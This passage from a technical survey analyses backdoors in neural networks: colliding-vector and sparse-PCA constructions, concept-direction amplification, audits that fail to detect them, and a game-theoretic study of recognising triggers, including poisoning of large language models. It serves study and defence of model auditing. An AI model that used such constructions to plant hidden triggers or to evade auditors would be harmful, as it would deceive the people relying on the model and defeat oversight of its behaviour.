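Before the paper on backdoors, *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studied such vectors in random matrices without a backdoor. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma doesn't rule them out, because the grid of all whole-number inputs contains far too many points for it to cover. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues gave evidence that finding strongly contracted points is much harder than their number would suggest.

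So an honest supplier and Snoogle deliver practically the same kind of network, with hundreds of trillions of colliding vectors, but Snoogle knows one of those vectors and the honest supplier knows none. Somebody with unlimited computing power could list all the colliding vectors of an honest network and pick one at random as the key. That network and key would have nearly the same joint distribution as Snoogle's. An auditor can't tell from the weights whether the supplier knows a colliding vector.

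The signature backdoor is different because Snoogle adds a circuit that the honest model lacks. With statistically undetectable backdoors, asking whether the network contains a vector that could serve as a key is pointless, because it almost always does.

### Where the hardness assumption enters

The strength half of the theorem does need the assumption that no efficient algorithm can find a non-zero vector of whole numbers whose product with $A$ is roughly within the bound above. If an outsider found two inputs with nearly equal outputs, the difference between those inputs would be such a vector. The later layers don't shrink distances much, so the first layer must already have brought the two inputs close together, which means the product of $A$ and their difference is small.

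Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) justify this assumption in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* with a reduction from lattice problems. Suppose Bob has a basis for a lattice, meaning a set of vectors whose whole-number combinations give all the lattice points. He wants to find lattice vectors shorter than those in his basis, and he has a program that finds colliding vectors.

1. Bob draws $n$ random Gaussian vectors, wide enough that each is about equally likely to land anywhere within a cell of the lattice.
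2. He records where in its cell each one landed, as fractions of the basis vectors. These fractions form the columns of a random matrix, which he gives to the program. (The fractions are uniform, not Gaussian, but the full proof deals with this.)
3. The program returns a plus or minus sign for each column, such that the signed columns add up to almost zero.
4. Bob adds up his Gaussian vectors with the same signs. The sum is almost a lattice point, and a small correction makes it exactly one.

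The length of the signed sum of Gaussian vectors doesn't depend on the length of Bob's basis vectors, and the correction is shorter than the basis vectors because the columns nearly cancelled. If the basis vectors were long, Bob now has a shorter vector.

Existing algorithms are far from disproving the assumption. Colliding vectors exist down to a $\kappa$ of about $2^{-n/m}$, but the best known efficient method reaches only about $\sqrt{m/n}$. For $n = 784$ and $m = 49$, these values are 0.000015 and 0.25, ignoring constants. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show that, if the lattice problems are hard, no efficient method can improve much on $\sqrt{m/n}$ when $n$ is a large enough power of $m$. They leave open whether the same holds when $n$ is only a fixed multiple of $m$.

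Bob's lattice has $m$ dimensions, which is a small number in the worked examples. Lattice problems in 49 dimensions are easy, and 100 is still small compared with the 500 or more used in practical encryption. Finding a colliding vector involves all $n$ inputs and may be much harder than solving these lattice problems, but the reduction provides little evidence about how hard it is at these sizes. The figure of $10^{27}$ describes how the formula grows, and nobody has shown that a real layer with 100 outputs would be that secure.

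The outsider sees Snoogle's matrix, but the assumption is about honest ones, so the proof also has to relate the two. A total variation distance of 0.25 would not be enough, because an attack that works 1% of the time on backdoored matrices might never work on honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues instead reuse their bound on $\mathbb{E}[N^2]$, which implies that an attack with success probability $p$ on backdoored matrices succeeds on honest ones with probability at least about $p^2$. A 1% attack would therefore work on at least about one honest matrix in 10,000, which the assumption also rules out.

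### Inputs that look the same to the network

Snoogle couldn't use this key for its profile-cleaning service, because if the bank's network rejects an application, it also rejects the application with $z$ added. The backdoor makes the network give the two inputs similar outputs, but it doesn't let the key holder choose those outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could plant stronger forms of control in the same way.

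*Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, calls such pairs semantic collisions and treats them as the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples. The two inputs in a collision differ in a way that should matter, but the difference has almost no effect on the output. The notes also adapt the cosine backdoor to produce collisions. Snoogle keeps weight vectors whose inner product with the key is close to a whole number instead of a half-integer, so adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by approximately a whole number of cycles and leaves its value nearly unchanged.

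A collision can do harm in a system that compares images by the network's output, because the key holder could visibly alter an image and still have the system match it to the original. Adding $z$ once changes each pixel by only one brightness level out of 256, which nobody would notice, so the key holder would have to add a large multiple of it. This works because $A$ nearly cancels multiples of $z$ too, although the remaining difference grows in proportion to the multiple. The altered image is always the original plus or minus some amount of the same random pattern, so the key holder can't use the key to make a photograph of one person match a photograph of another.

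### Ankle boots and search algorithms

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten categories, each $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels. They trained the network to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar images. They avoided a classifier because its last layer would compress everything into ten scores, which the theorem doesn't allow.

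The first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs. A linear classifier on the finished embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. The researchers first made the images greyer, so that no pixel would leave the permitted range, and then added a scaled-up $z$ to make the change visible. This lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, an ankle boot covered in the backdoor's pattern ended up much closer to the original boot than a different ankle boot did.

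The demonstration shows that a network of this kind can learn something useful and that the planted vector works, but it doesn't test the theorem. With so little compression, $2^{n/m}$ is only about 8, so the guaranteed strength is about $0.02/\beta$, which guarantees nothing. The bound on the distance is about 0.57, even leaving out constants and the logarithmic factor. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for particular network sizes to future work.

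In a separate test, they planted a much stronger vector in single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs, then ran three search algorithms to try to match it. The planted vector left a remainder of between $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ and $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$. The best remainder any algorithm found was between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger.

These layers lie outside the range in which the backdoor is statistically undetectable. A matrix of that size without a backdoor almost certainly has no vector that good, so an auditor with unlimited time could search for one and treat it as proof of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that such backdoors may still be computationally undetectable, but they have no proof. The only check they report on the weights was a test of whether they follow a bell curve, which found nothing unusual in any row of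 the 30-output layer.

They also ran the lattice algorithm LLL on layers with up to 50 inputs. LLL finds the planted vector if Snoogle makes it too strong, so a trainer has to limit its strength. They expect rounding errors to make LLL fail on larger layers. That seems optimistic, since a cryptanalyst could use higher-precision arithmetic and stronger lattice algorithms.

### Proving who trained a model

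A trainer can also use this construction honestly, by planting $z$ and later revealing it as evidence that the network is hers. Anyone can check the claim without the weights by running the network on the all-zero vector and on $z$ and seeing whether the outputs are nearly equal. Under the hardness assumption, nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes, even with full access to the network.

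This watermark, unlike Ngo and colleagues', has no separate part that a thief could find and remove. Planting $z$ changes the network's accuracy by at most the small distance in the theorem.

The simple version works only once, because anyone who sees $z$ can present it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof instead, a protocol in which the trainer convinces others that she knows a suitable $z$ without revealing it. Such proofs are often slow, but the researchers expect this one to be practical because the check is simple.

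The guarantee covers the network exactly as the trainer released it. A thief could apply the same small correction to the first layer of a stolen copy, using his own vector, and then have a valid proof for the altered copy. To settle the dispute, the trainer would need other evidence, such as a dated record of the original network.

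## What counts as a clean model: the dispute over pretrained networks

An auditor's advantage and the term "undetectable" are both undefined until we specify which models count as clean. This is easy to specify for backdoors hidden in random weights, because an honest supplier samples the layer's weights from a known distribution.

A network trained end to end also comes from a distribution of clean models. Anyone with the data and enough computing power could draw another model from it by rerunning the training with new random numbers. But no known formula describes this distribution, because training adjusts every weight many times in response to the data and all the other weights.

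In the usual proof, Bob puts numbers of unknown origin into the first layer. This doesn't work for a fully trained network, because replacing the trained weights in any layer with Gaussian numbers would ruin the network. Eggen and colleagues expect that a proof for such networks would need a mathematical description of trained weights, which is an open problem.

Each construction therefore comes with its own clean reference distribution:

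| Construction | Clean models used for comparison | Undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Signature circuit (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Whatever the honest training procedure returns | Proved, for auditors who can only query |
| Cosine and ReLU layers (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Networks with an honestly random hidden layer | Proved under hardness assumptions |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Honest networks that the supplier has also obfuscated | Proved under hardness assumptions |
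| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Honest training on top of a frozen Gaussian layer | Proved without a hardness assumption |
| Noise and a hidden direction (Choudhary and colleagues) | One pretrained network plus Gaussian noise | Proved under a hardness assumption |
| Amplified direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Ordinary trained networks, distribution unknown | Conjectured |

The last two constructions, both from May 2026, extend the sparse PCA backdoor to the kinds of image classifiers people use in practice. Only one has a proof, and it uses an artificial reference, while the other uses a natural one.

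### A reference built around one network

Choudhary and colleagues start from a single pretrained classifier. Its encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and one or more final layers turn that list into a score for each class. The attack leaves the encoder alone and changes some of the weight vectors in the final layers. Each of these vectors $w$ becomes

$$\tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s.$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every coordinate, and $s$ is a secret sparse direction that all the altered vectors in a layer share. The random number $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and differs from vector to vector. The trigger is a small change to the image that moves the encoder's output along $s$. The altered weights then turn this movement into a high score for the class Snoogle chose.

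The noise $\eta$ does nothing for the attack. Its purpose is to create a population of clean models, which receive the noise but not the hidden component, so that $w' = w + \eta$. After subtracting $w$ and dividing by $\tau$, an auditor who wants to tell the two populations apart has to decide between

$$N(0, I) \quad\text{and}\quad N(0,\; I + \theta ss^{\mathsf T}), \qquad \theta = \sigma^2/\tau^2,$$

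which is exactly the sparse PCA problem. If Bob has samples from one of these distributions, he can multiply them by $\tau$, add them to the pretrained weights and give the network to Alice. Any efficient auditor who beats chance by a constant margin would therefore solve sparse PCA. Bob doesn't need to know how training produced $w$, because he treats it as fixed and public.

The proof is less convincing for networks with several final layers. The secret direction in one layer depends on the random numbers $\xi$ in the layer before, but Bob doesn't know the direction in his samples, so he can't match it to the previous layer. Choudhary and colleagues argue that an auditor couldn't exploit the mismatch, since she would first have to recover the earlier layer's secret direction. That is plausible, but it isn't a reduction, because noticing that two layers are related might be easier than recovering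 either secret. Of the three architectures they tested, only the smallest has more than one final layer.

### The same function, the same verdict

So far, the theorem only compares two kinds of noisy network. To make it a theorem about detecting backdoors, Choudhary and colleagues have to show that the network with noise alone is clean.

One side of the dispute defines cleanness by behaviour. A classifier is clean if it does its task and doesn't respond to a trigger that an attacker has planted. Two classifiers that give the same label to every input are therefore either both clean or both backdoored, and a sound detector must return the same verdict on them. The pretrained network is assumed to be clean. If adding noise to its weights doesn't change any labels, the noisy network is also clean, however strange its weights look. Because the backdoored network is built to be indistinguishable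 from this noisy one, an efficient detector that flags the backdoored network must flag the clean, noisy one almost as often.

On this view, a sound detector has to work on every clean model. One clean population that it can't separate from backdoored models is therefore enough to defeat it, even though no honest supplier would add the noise.

The standard is hard to apply because it depends on a model's history. An auditor can't tell from behaviour alone whether an attacker planted a trigger, and can't tell even from the weights if the backdoor is statistically undetectable. Choudhary and colleagues avoid this difficulty by starting from a network whose history they know.

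### What happens near a decision boundary

The argument works only if the noise leaves the labels unchanged. Choudhary and colleagues derive this from the network's margin, the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. If an image has a margin of at least $\gamma$ and the noise moves every score by less than $\gamma/2$, the highest score stays the highest. They assume that nearly all inputs from the data distribution have such a margin, and that the noise is small enough to stay within this bound.

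Every classifier of this kind has inputs with almost no margin. Its scores change continuously, so as an image changes gradually from a clear cat to a clear dog, two classes must tie for the highest score somewhere along the way. Near such a tie, a little noise can change the label. The noisy network therefore computes nearly, but not exactly, the same function as the original. The lemma covers only inputs with enough margin, although the paper summarizes it as covering every input.

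The two networks gave the same label to between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images, depending on the architecture and dataset, so the noise changed at most about one label in 35. The margin condition, which guarantees agreement but is not required for it, held for at least 99.6% of images on the largest architecture but only 77% to 88% on the smallest.

Computing nearly the same function as a clean network isn't enough to make a network clean, because a good backdoored network also agrees with the original on nearly all ordinary images. Disagreement on a few borderline images wouldn't make the noisy network backdoored. The verdict depends on whether it agrees with the original on triggered images. The margin assumption doesn't cover those, because it concerns the ordinary data distribution, and a trigger moves images away from it.

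Here the experiments help more than the lemma. Choudhary and colleagues took the triggers they had made for the backdoored networks and applied them to the original and noisy networks. The triggers' success rates on the original and noisy networks differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the noise alone doesn't create a response to those triggers, and it would be surprising if random noise created a response to others.

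### Nine configurations and a loss of accuracy

Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures on three datasets, with ten random seeds for each combination. The architectures were ConvNet, a small convolutional network; ResNet-18, a deeper one; and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column of the table shows the trigger's success after the researchers fine-tuned the final layers for 20 passes over a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set.

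| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, original → backdoored (%) | Trigger success (%) | Trigger success after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 → 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 → 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 → 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 → 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 → 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 → 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
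| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 → 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 → 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 → 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The attack works, though unevenly. On traffic signs, the success rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points.

The accuracy results are a bigger problem for the claim of undetectability. Choudhary and colleagues give the loss in accuracy as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but their detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The noise alone lowers accuracy by at most about a quarter of a point, so nearly all of the loss comes from the hidden component. An auditor could therefore test for the backdoor by measuring accuracy. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the clean networks score 94.3% with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the backdoored ones 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. If she flags everything below 93%, and the scores roughly follow bell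 curves, her advantage is about 0.93.

This test is efficient and uses only information that the auditor can have under the theorem. The proof treats the pretrained network as known, so she may know how accurate it was. The test would fail if these ResNets were in the range where the theorem's guarantee is meaningful. For the ViT on CIFAR-10, the loss in accuracy is about as small as the variation between training runs, so accuracy is much less informative.

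A real bank is in a weaker position than the auditor in the proof, because it has only the network that Snoogle delivered and can't know how well the clean version would have done. It could look up what other people achieve with the same architecture on a public benchmark, but a score of 85% on its own loan data might just mean that loans are hard to predict.

Fine-tuning can also reverse most of the accuracy loss that could reveal a backdoor, while leaving the backdoor in place. On CIFAR-10, one pass of fine-tuning raised the backdoored ConvNet's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%. The trigger still worked more than 99% of the time after all 20 passes.

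### Three detectors

Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors on the backdoored networks and the noisy clean ones. Neural Cleanse searches for triggers in the image, FeatureRE searches in the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches in both. The mean advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, which averages to 0.12 overall.

These averages use absolute values, so a detector gets credit even where it flags clean networks more often than backdoored ones. The totals across all ninety networks of each kind are clearer. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 backdoored and 31 clean networks, and FeatureRE flagged 29 backdoored and 28 clean. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every network in a configuration or none. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored and 15 clean networks, which looks like a weak but real signal.

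So two of the detectors are useless here and the third isn't much good. Choudhary and colleagues say that the experiments only illustrate the theorem, which is meant to cover every efficient detector, including ones designed with full knowledge of the attack. They also write that a detector's advantage against the noisy networks carries over to the original ones, because the two behave alike. That holds for a detector that uses only the networks' behaviour, but a program that reads the weights could give quite different results on the two.

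### A limit that applies only to very wide layers

The theorem requires the hidden component to be weak compared with the noise. If a layer has $d$ inputs, $t$ altered weight vectors and a secret direction with $k$ non-zero coordinates, the ratio $\theta$ must become much smaller than

$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}$$

as the layer gets wider. The ResNet-18 in the experiments has $d = 512$, $k = 22$ and, for ten classes, $t = 10$, so the limit is about 17, ignoring constants. The ratios that Choudhary and colleagues report for it correspond to a $\theta$ between about 9,200 and 25,600. The other two architectures exceed their limits by factors of several hundred as well.

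They respond that the condition is asymptotic. Across their three architectures, $\theta/k$ shows no systematic increase with layer width, which they call compatible with the theorem. The condition only requires $\theta/k$ to fall behind $\sqrt{\log d/t}$, which grows without bound but extremely slowly. With ten altered vectors and $\theta/k$ fixed at 419, the lowest value they give for ResNet-18, the two sides would become equal at a layer width about 760,000 digits long.

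Proofs about encryption are also asymptotic, so cryptographers estimate how long the best known attack would take at the sizes people use. Nobody has reported such an estimate for these classifiers, and the accuracy test suggests it would be discouraging for Snoogle.

The experiments also depart from the theorem in how they choose the secret direction. Sparse PCA is believed to be hard when the direction is random. In the tested version, Choudhary and colleagues derive the direction from the encoder's response to an optimised trigger, and it is sparse only after a rotation of the coordinates. They argue that the direction is random enough because the result of the optimisation is unpredictable. But an auditor has the same encoder and could run similar optimisations, and no proof shows that these would fail to help her guess the direction.

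### Directions that training has already made

Eggen and colleagues look for a secret direction in the network's existing structure. A classifier that can tell deer from horses must represent them differently, so its activations contain a direction that leads from "deer" to "horse". Interpretability researchers call this a concept activation vector. They find it by training a linear classifier to separate two sets of activations, then taking the direction at right angles to the boundary.

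Snoogle amplifies a sparse version of this direction in the weights just before the output, then computes a trigger that pushes images of one class along it. The finished network has the same architecture as the original and differs only in the output layer. Eggen and colleagues conclude that such channels exist in all trained networks, and that an attacker only has to find one.

They tested a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three datasets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue). For each of 16 pairs of classes, they measured how often the trigger turned an image of the first class into the second. On the backdoored networks, the trigger succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time.

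The same triggered images also fooled the clean networks, with success rates from 0% to 96%. For the ViT on blood cells, the amplification raised the rate at which basophils were misclassified as eosinophils from 0% to 89%. For fat tissue misclassified as background, it raised the rate only from 96% to 100%. The average gain over all 16 pairs was 40 percentage points.

Even this probably overstates what the backdoor adds. Eggen and colleagues optimised each trigger against the backdoored network and then tried it on the clean one. Someone who optimised a trigger against the clean network might do considerably better. Eggen and colleagues didn't measure that, or how well an outsider could do against the backdoored network, so the backdoor's strength in the sense that Bogdanov and colleagues use is unknown.

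Clean accuracy fell by at most 3 points on the ViT and by up to 9 on the ResNet, where the largest drop was on tissue images. In one test with blood cells, the weakest amplification left accuracy at 98.2%, but the trigger worked only 24% of the time. The strongest amplification made the trigger work every time but lowered accuracy to 80.7%. Intermediate values kept accuracy high and the trigger reliable.

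Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target class for any of the 16 pairs. Eggen and colleagues don't report how often it raised an alarm on clean networks, so the result gives a detection rate but not an advantage. Another detector, SmoothInv, which is designed to reconstruct the trigger from a single image, also found effective triggers for classes other than the target, making it hard to tell which class Snoogle had chosen.

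### A conjecture about natural variation

Eggen and colleagues don't claim a proof. They describe the auditor's task as a choice between two hypotheses about the weights in front of her. Either the weights come from the distribution of ordinary trained networks,

$$\mu(0, S),$$

or they come from a version with extra variance along the amplified direction $\nu$,

$$\mu(0,\; S' + \theta\nu\nu^{\mathsf T}).$$

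Nobody knows the distribution $\mu$ or the matrices $S$ and $S'$, which describe how trained weights vary together. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, for suitable settings, no practical test can reject the first hypothesis at a useful success rate.

Eggen and colleagues give a different reason from the one behind sparse PCA, where the auditor fails because she can't find the secret direction among an enormous number of candidates. They assume she knows the direction and the strength of the amplification, since she could estimate the direction by separating the classes herself. She can then quickly measure the variance along it, but she can't tell whether the value is unusual. A direction with very high variance would be suspicious in a random matrix, but training creates such directions whenever it learns a useful feature.

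The conjecture is therefore mainly about how much honest networks vary, and little of the cryptography carries over. That makes the conjecture easier to test than a hardness assumption. An auditor who trained a few hundred clean networks of the same type could see how the variance along such directions is distributed, and where Snoogle's network falls. Eggen and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the auditor lacks the data, computers or expertise to train clean models. That assumption is realistic for a bank that outsources its training, but much less so for a government institute or a rival laboratory.

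They also admit that they have no rule for how strong the amplification may be before the conjecture fails, or for how large the layer must be.

### Natural weights or equivalent behaviour

Choudhary and colleagues' theorem shows that a backdoored network resembles a reference network with artificial noise. Eggen and colleagues object that this reference is neither the original network nor one that training would naturally produce. The theorem does not show whether the backdoored network or the reference resembles a network straight from training.

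They also object that the proof relies on ReLU units, while many modern networks use smoother alternatives. This objection seems less serious. The proof that the trigger's signal passes through a layer depends on ReLU, but the reduction from sparse PCA concerns only the weights and works for any activation function. The ResNet-18 and the ViT in the experiments have just one altered layer, and it produces the class scores directly.

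Choudhary and colleagues' argument provides a reply to the main objection. If an auditor rejects networks because they contain artificial noise, her test detects noise and rejects networks that behave just like a clean one. Choudhary and colleagues insist that constructing the reference by hand doesn't weaken the guarantee, because all that matters is whether the auditor judges each model correctly.

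The reply works against anyone who promises a detector that is right about every possible model. It is less persuasive for the bank, whose detector can be wrong about models that nobody sells. A rule that rejects both noisy populations would catch Snoogle and would wrongly reject only suppliers who add pointless noise to their weights. The bank can similarly defeat the obfuscated backdoors by refusing any network it can't read.

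With obfuscation, however, the bank can easily see that something is odd, while a small amount of noise in trained weights may be much harder to notice. The bank can apply the rule only if it can tell noisy networks from ordinary trained ones, and neither paper settles whether it can. If it can't, backdoored networks resemble noisy ones and noisy ones resemble ordinary ones, which is nearly the result Choudhary and colleagues want. But whether noisy networks resemble ordinary ones depends on the distribution of trained weights, the same unknown that keeps Eggen and colleagues from a proof.

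### When the auditor has the original

All this changes if the auditor also has the network as it was before Snoogle altered it. That can happen if Snoogle modified a public model and republished it. If Snoogle trained the network itself, it may be the only one that ever had a clean copy.

Eggen and colleagues make no claim about this case. An auditor who compares the two networks would find that only the output layer differs. People often retrain only the last layer for honest reasons, so this wouldn't prove bad intent. But she would know where to look, and she could run the original and altered layers on the same activations.

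The theorem still formally applies to the noise-based attack, since the reduction gives the auditor the original weights from the start. She would see at once that somebody had changed the final layers, but according to the theorem, she couldn't efficiently tell whether the change was pure noise or noise with a hidden direction.

At the sizes in the experiments, she could almost certainly find the hidden direction. Once she has subtracted the original weights, an ordinary spectral test should reveal it if $\theta$ is well above $\sqrt{d/t}$. For the ResNet-18, $\sqrt{d/t}$ is about 7 and $\theta$ is at least 9,200. In each altered weight vector, the squared length of the hidden component is on average about 18 times that of the noise, so the noise does very little to hide it.

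A wider layer wouldn't help, because Choudhary and colleagues set $k$ to about $\sqrt d$. If $\theta$ stays proportional to $k$, it grows exactly as fast as the spectral test's threshold. (This also exposes a small flaw in their hardness assumption. When $k$ is as large as $\sqrt d$, the assumption declares some values of $\theta$ safe that a spectral test can detect. A smaller $k$ would avoid this.)

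The bank may not need to answer the question, since it can discard Snoogle's version and use the original. It can't do this when the backdoor is hidden in random weights, because Snoogle rigs those weights before training begins and a clean version of the network never exists.

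## Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A bank that can't tell whether Snoogle's model has a backdoor could still check each application as it arrives. If it recognises one as a trigger, it can refuse that application and keep using the model. Christiano and colleagues modelled this task as a game and worked out when the bank's side can win.

### A game about one input

An attacker and a defender play a game with functions that map strings of $n$ bits to 0 or 1 ("deny" or "approve"). The functions all come from a class $\mathcal F$ that both players know, such as all neural networks of a certain size.

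1. The attacker chooses an input distribution $\mathcal D$ and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker, who now knows $x^*$, chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. She has to work out which.

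The defender sees the whole function and can run it on as many random inputs as she likes, but she never sees the other function. The attacker knows her strategy in advance. Guessing wins half the time. $\mathcal F$ is defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

In the results below, the trigger is one whole input drawn from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. Snoogle's keys instead alter any application a customer brings, and the altered version may look quite unlike a random one. The results therefore don't settle whether the bank could spot Snoogle's customers.

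### Why chance has to pick the trigger

Suppose the attacker could choose the trigger himself. Take a classifier $g$ and an ordinary application $x_0$. If $g$ is the original function, the defender should accept the pair $(g, x_0)$. But the attacker could also have started with a classifier that differs from $g$ only on $x_0$, then used $g$ as the backdoored function and $x_0$ as the trigger. The defender would receive the same pair, but should now reject it. If $\mathcal F$ contains both classifiers, she can't do better than guessing at random.

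The order of the steps matters for the same reason. An attacker who knew $x^*$ before choosing $f$ could build an oddity into $f$ at that input, then remove it to produce $f^*$. Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose $f$ before anyone knows $x^*$, so $f$ can't treat that input specially.

### The VC dimension

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $\mathcal F$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in $\mathcal F$ can label in every possible way.

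Suppose $\mathcal F$ consists of rules that approve a loan if the amount lies between a lower and an upper limit. Two amounts, say 10,000 and 20,000, have four possible combinations of approvals and denials, and $\mathcal F$ contains a rule that produces each one. With three amounts, no rule approves the smallest and the largest but denies the one in between, so the VC dimension of $\mathcal F$ is 2. For a neural network, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

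If the VC dimension is $d$, the defender's best possible chance of winning lies between

$$1 - 15\,d\,\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \tfrac12 (d-1)\,\varepsilon,$$

except that it never falls below one half. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, she can win at least 98.5% of the time, but no more than 99.95%.

A rarer backdoor is easier to recognise when its trigger arrives but harder to find by testing. For a network with $d$ equal to a million, the formula guarantees 99% only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 1.5 billion.

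The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes $d$ inputs that $\mathcal F$ can label in every possible way and labels all but one of them at random. To plant the backdoor, he flips the label of $x^*$. The labels are still random, so the defender can't detect the flip. However, each randomly labelled input can have probability at most $\varepsilon$, or the flip would change the function on too much of the distribution. Together these inputs make up about $d\varepsilon$ of the distribution, and the defender loses half of the games in which $x^*$ is one of them.

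### Learning what the original would have answered

The lower limit comes from a strategy for the defender. She tries to predict the original function's output on the input she receives, and rejects the input if her prediction differs from the output of the function she was given.

To make the prediction, she runs the function on random inputs and learns a new function from the results. If she has $f^*$, some of these examples might come from the small region where it disagrees with $f$, and her learner might pick up the backdoor. She learns from only about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples at a time, so each batch has at least an 80% chance of containing no such example. Then she repeats this with fresh batches and takes a majority vote.

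In the example with $d = 1{,}000$, each batch has about 200,000 examples. With that many clean examples, a classic method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth mispredicts a random input at most 0.5% of the time. This bound is an average over inputs, so the proof again needs a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose $x^*$ would choose an input that the learner gets wrong.

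Christiano and colleagues also give a strategy that needs no relearning. The defender picks a random function close to the one she received and checks whether the two give the same answer on the input. The probability of picking a function falls exponentially as it disagrees more with the original. The guarantee is worse only by a logarithmic factor. For a neural network, she might approximate this by adding random noise to the weights, which should take much less computation than training a new network for every vote.

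### Defenders with limited time

The classic prediction method takes exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can almost always learn a good approximation of any function in the class from random examples, whatever the input distribution. For such a class, the defender can use this faster algorithm in the same voting strategy. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided $\varepsilon$ is below some polynomially small bound.

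The converse is false, at least if everyone can consult a shared table of random bits too large to read in full. A counterexample is a set of $2^n$ functions, each of which gets its answers from a different part of the table. No efficient learner can predict these answers, because they have no pattern. But any two functions in the set disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid $f^*$, and the defender wins by accepting everything.

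The defender wins in that case only because the attacker can't plant a backdoor, so Christiano and colleagues extend the class by letting each function make an exception for one input. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the function's description includes the exceptional input, so the defender can compare it with the input she received. Learning is still impossible. They conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the random table.

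#### A trigger nobody can recognise

Efficient defence is impossible for general polynomial-size Boolean circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The attacker uses a puncturable pseudorandom function $C_K$, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key $K$. The attacker can use $K$ to make a "punctured" key, which lets its holder compute the function everywhere except at $x^*$. To someone with only this key, the value at $x^*$ still looks like a coin toss.

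The original function is an obfuscated version of $C_K$. The backdoored function is an obfuscated circuit that stores the wrong answer, $1 - C_K(x^*)$, for $x^*$ and uses the punctured key for every other input.

The proof compares the original and backdoored circuits with a third circuit, which uses the punctured key but stores the correct bit. This third circuit computes the same function as the original, so iO hides the difference between them. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in the stored bit, and a defender who could tell whether that bit was correct could predict the pseudorandom function at the punctured point.

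A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, because $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-n}$ while the VC dimension of the class is polynomial. A defender who had $K$ would also win easily by computing $C_K(x^*)$ and comparing.

The proof shows that no efficient defence works for every circuit. We can infer much less from it about loan classifiers, because the original function in the proof gives answers that look random. Unlike the defender in the proof, a bank usually has some independent idea of which applicants deserve a loan.

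#### When the attacker can only poison the data

The attacker in the game writes $f^*$ directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a weaker attacker, who can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. Training must then use the labels to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so it can't plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. If training can plant the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a working copy.

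Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction began to succeed together. When learning the rule amounted to solving a problem related to LWE, neither rose above chance.

The argument is sound, but it generously assumes that the defender has labelled triggers. As Kaneko points out, access to the weights doesn't provide them. The result could help a bank that has already caught many triggered applications, but not a bank facing its first.

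### Counting questions in a decision tree

Decision trees are Christiano and colleagues' most concrete example of a defence that works without learning. A decision tree applies yes/no tests to the input, and each result determines the next test, until the tree reaches a leaf that contains the decision.

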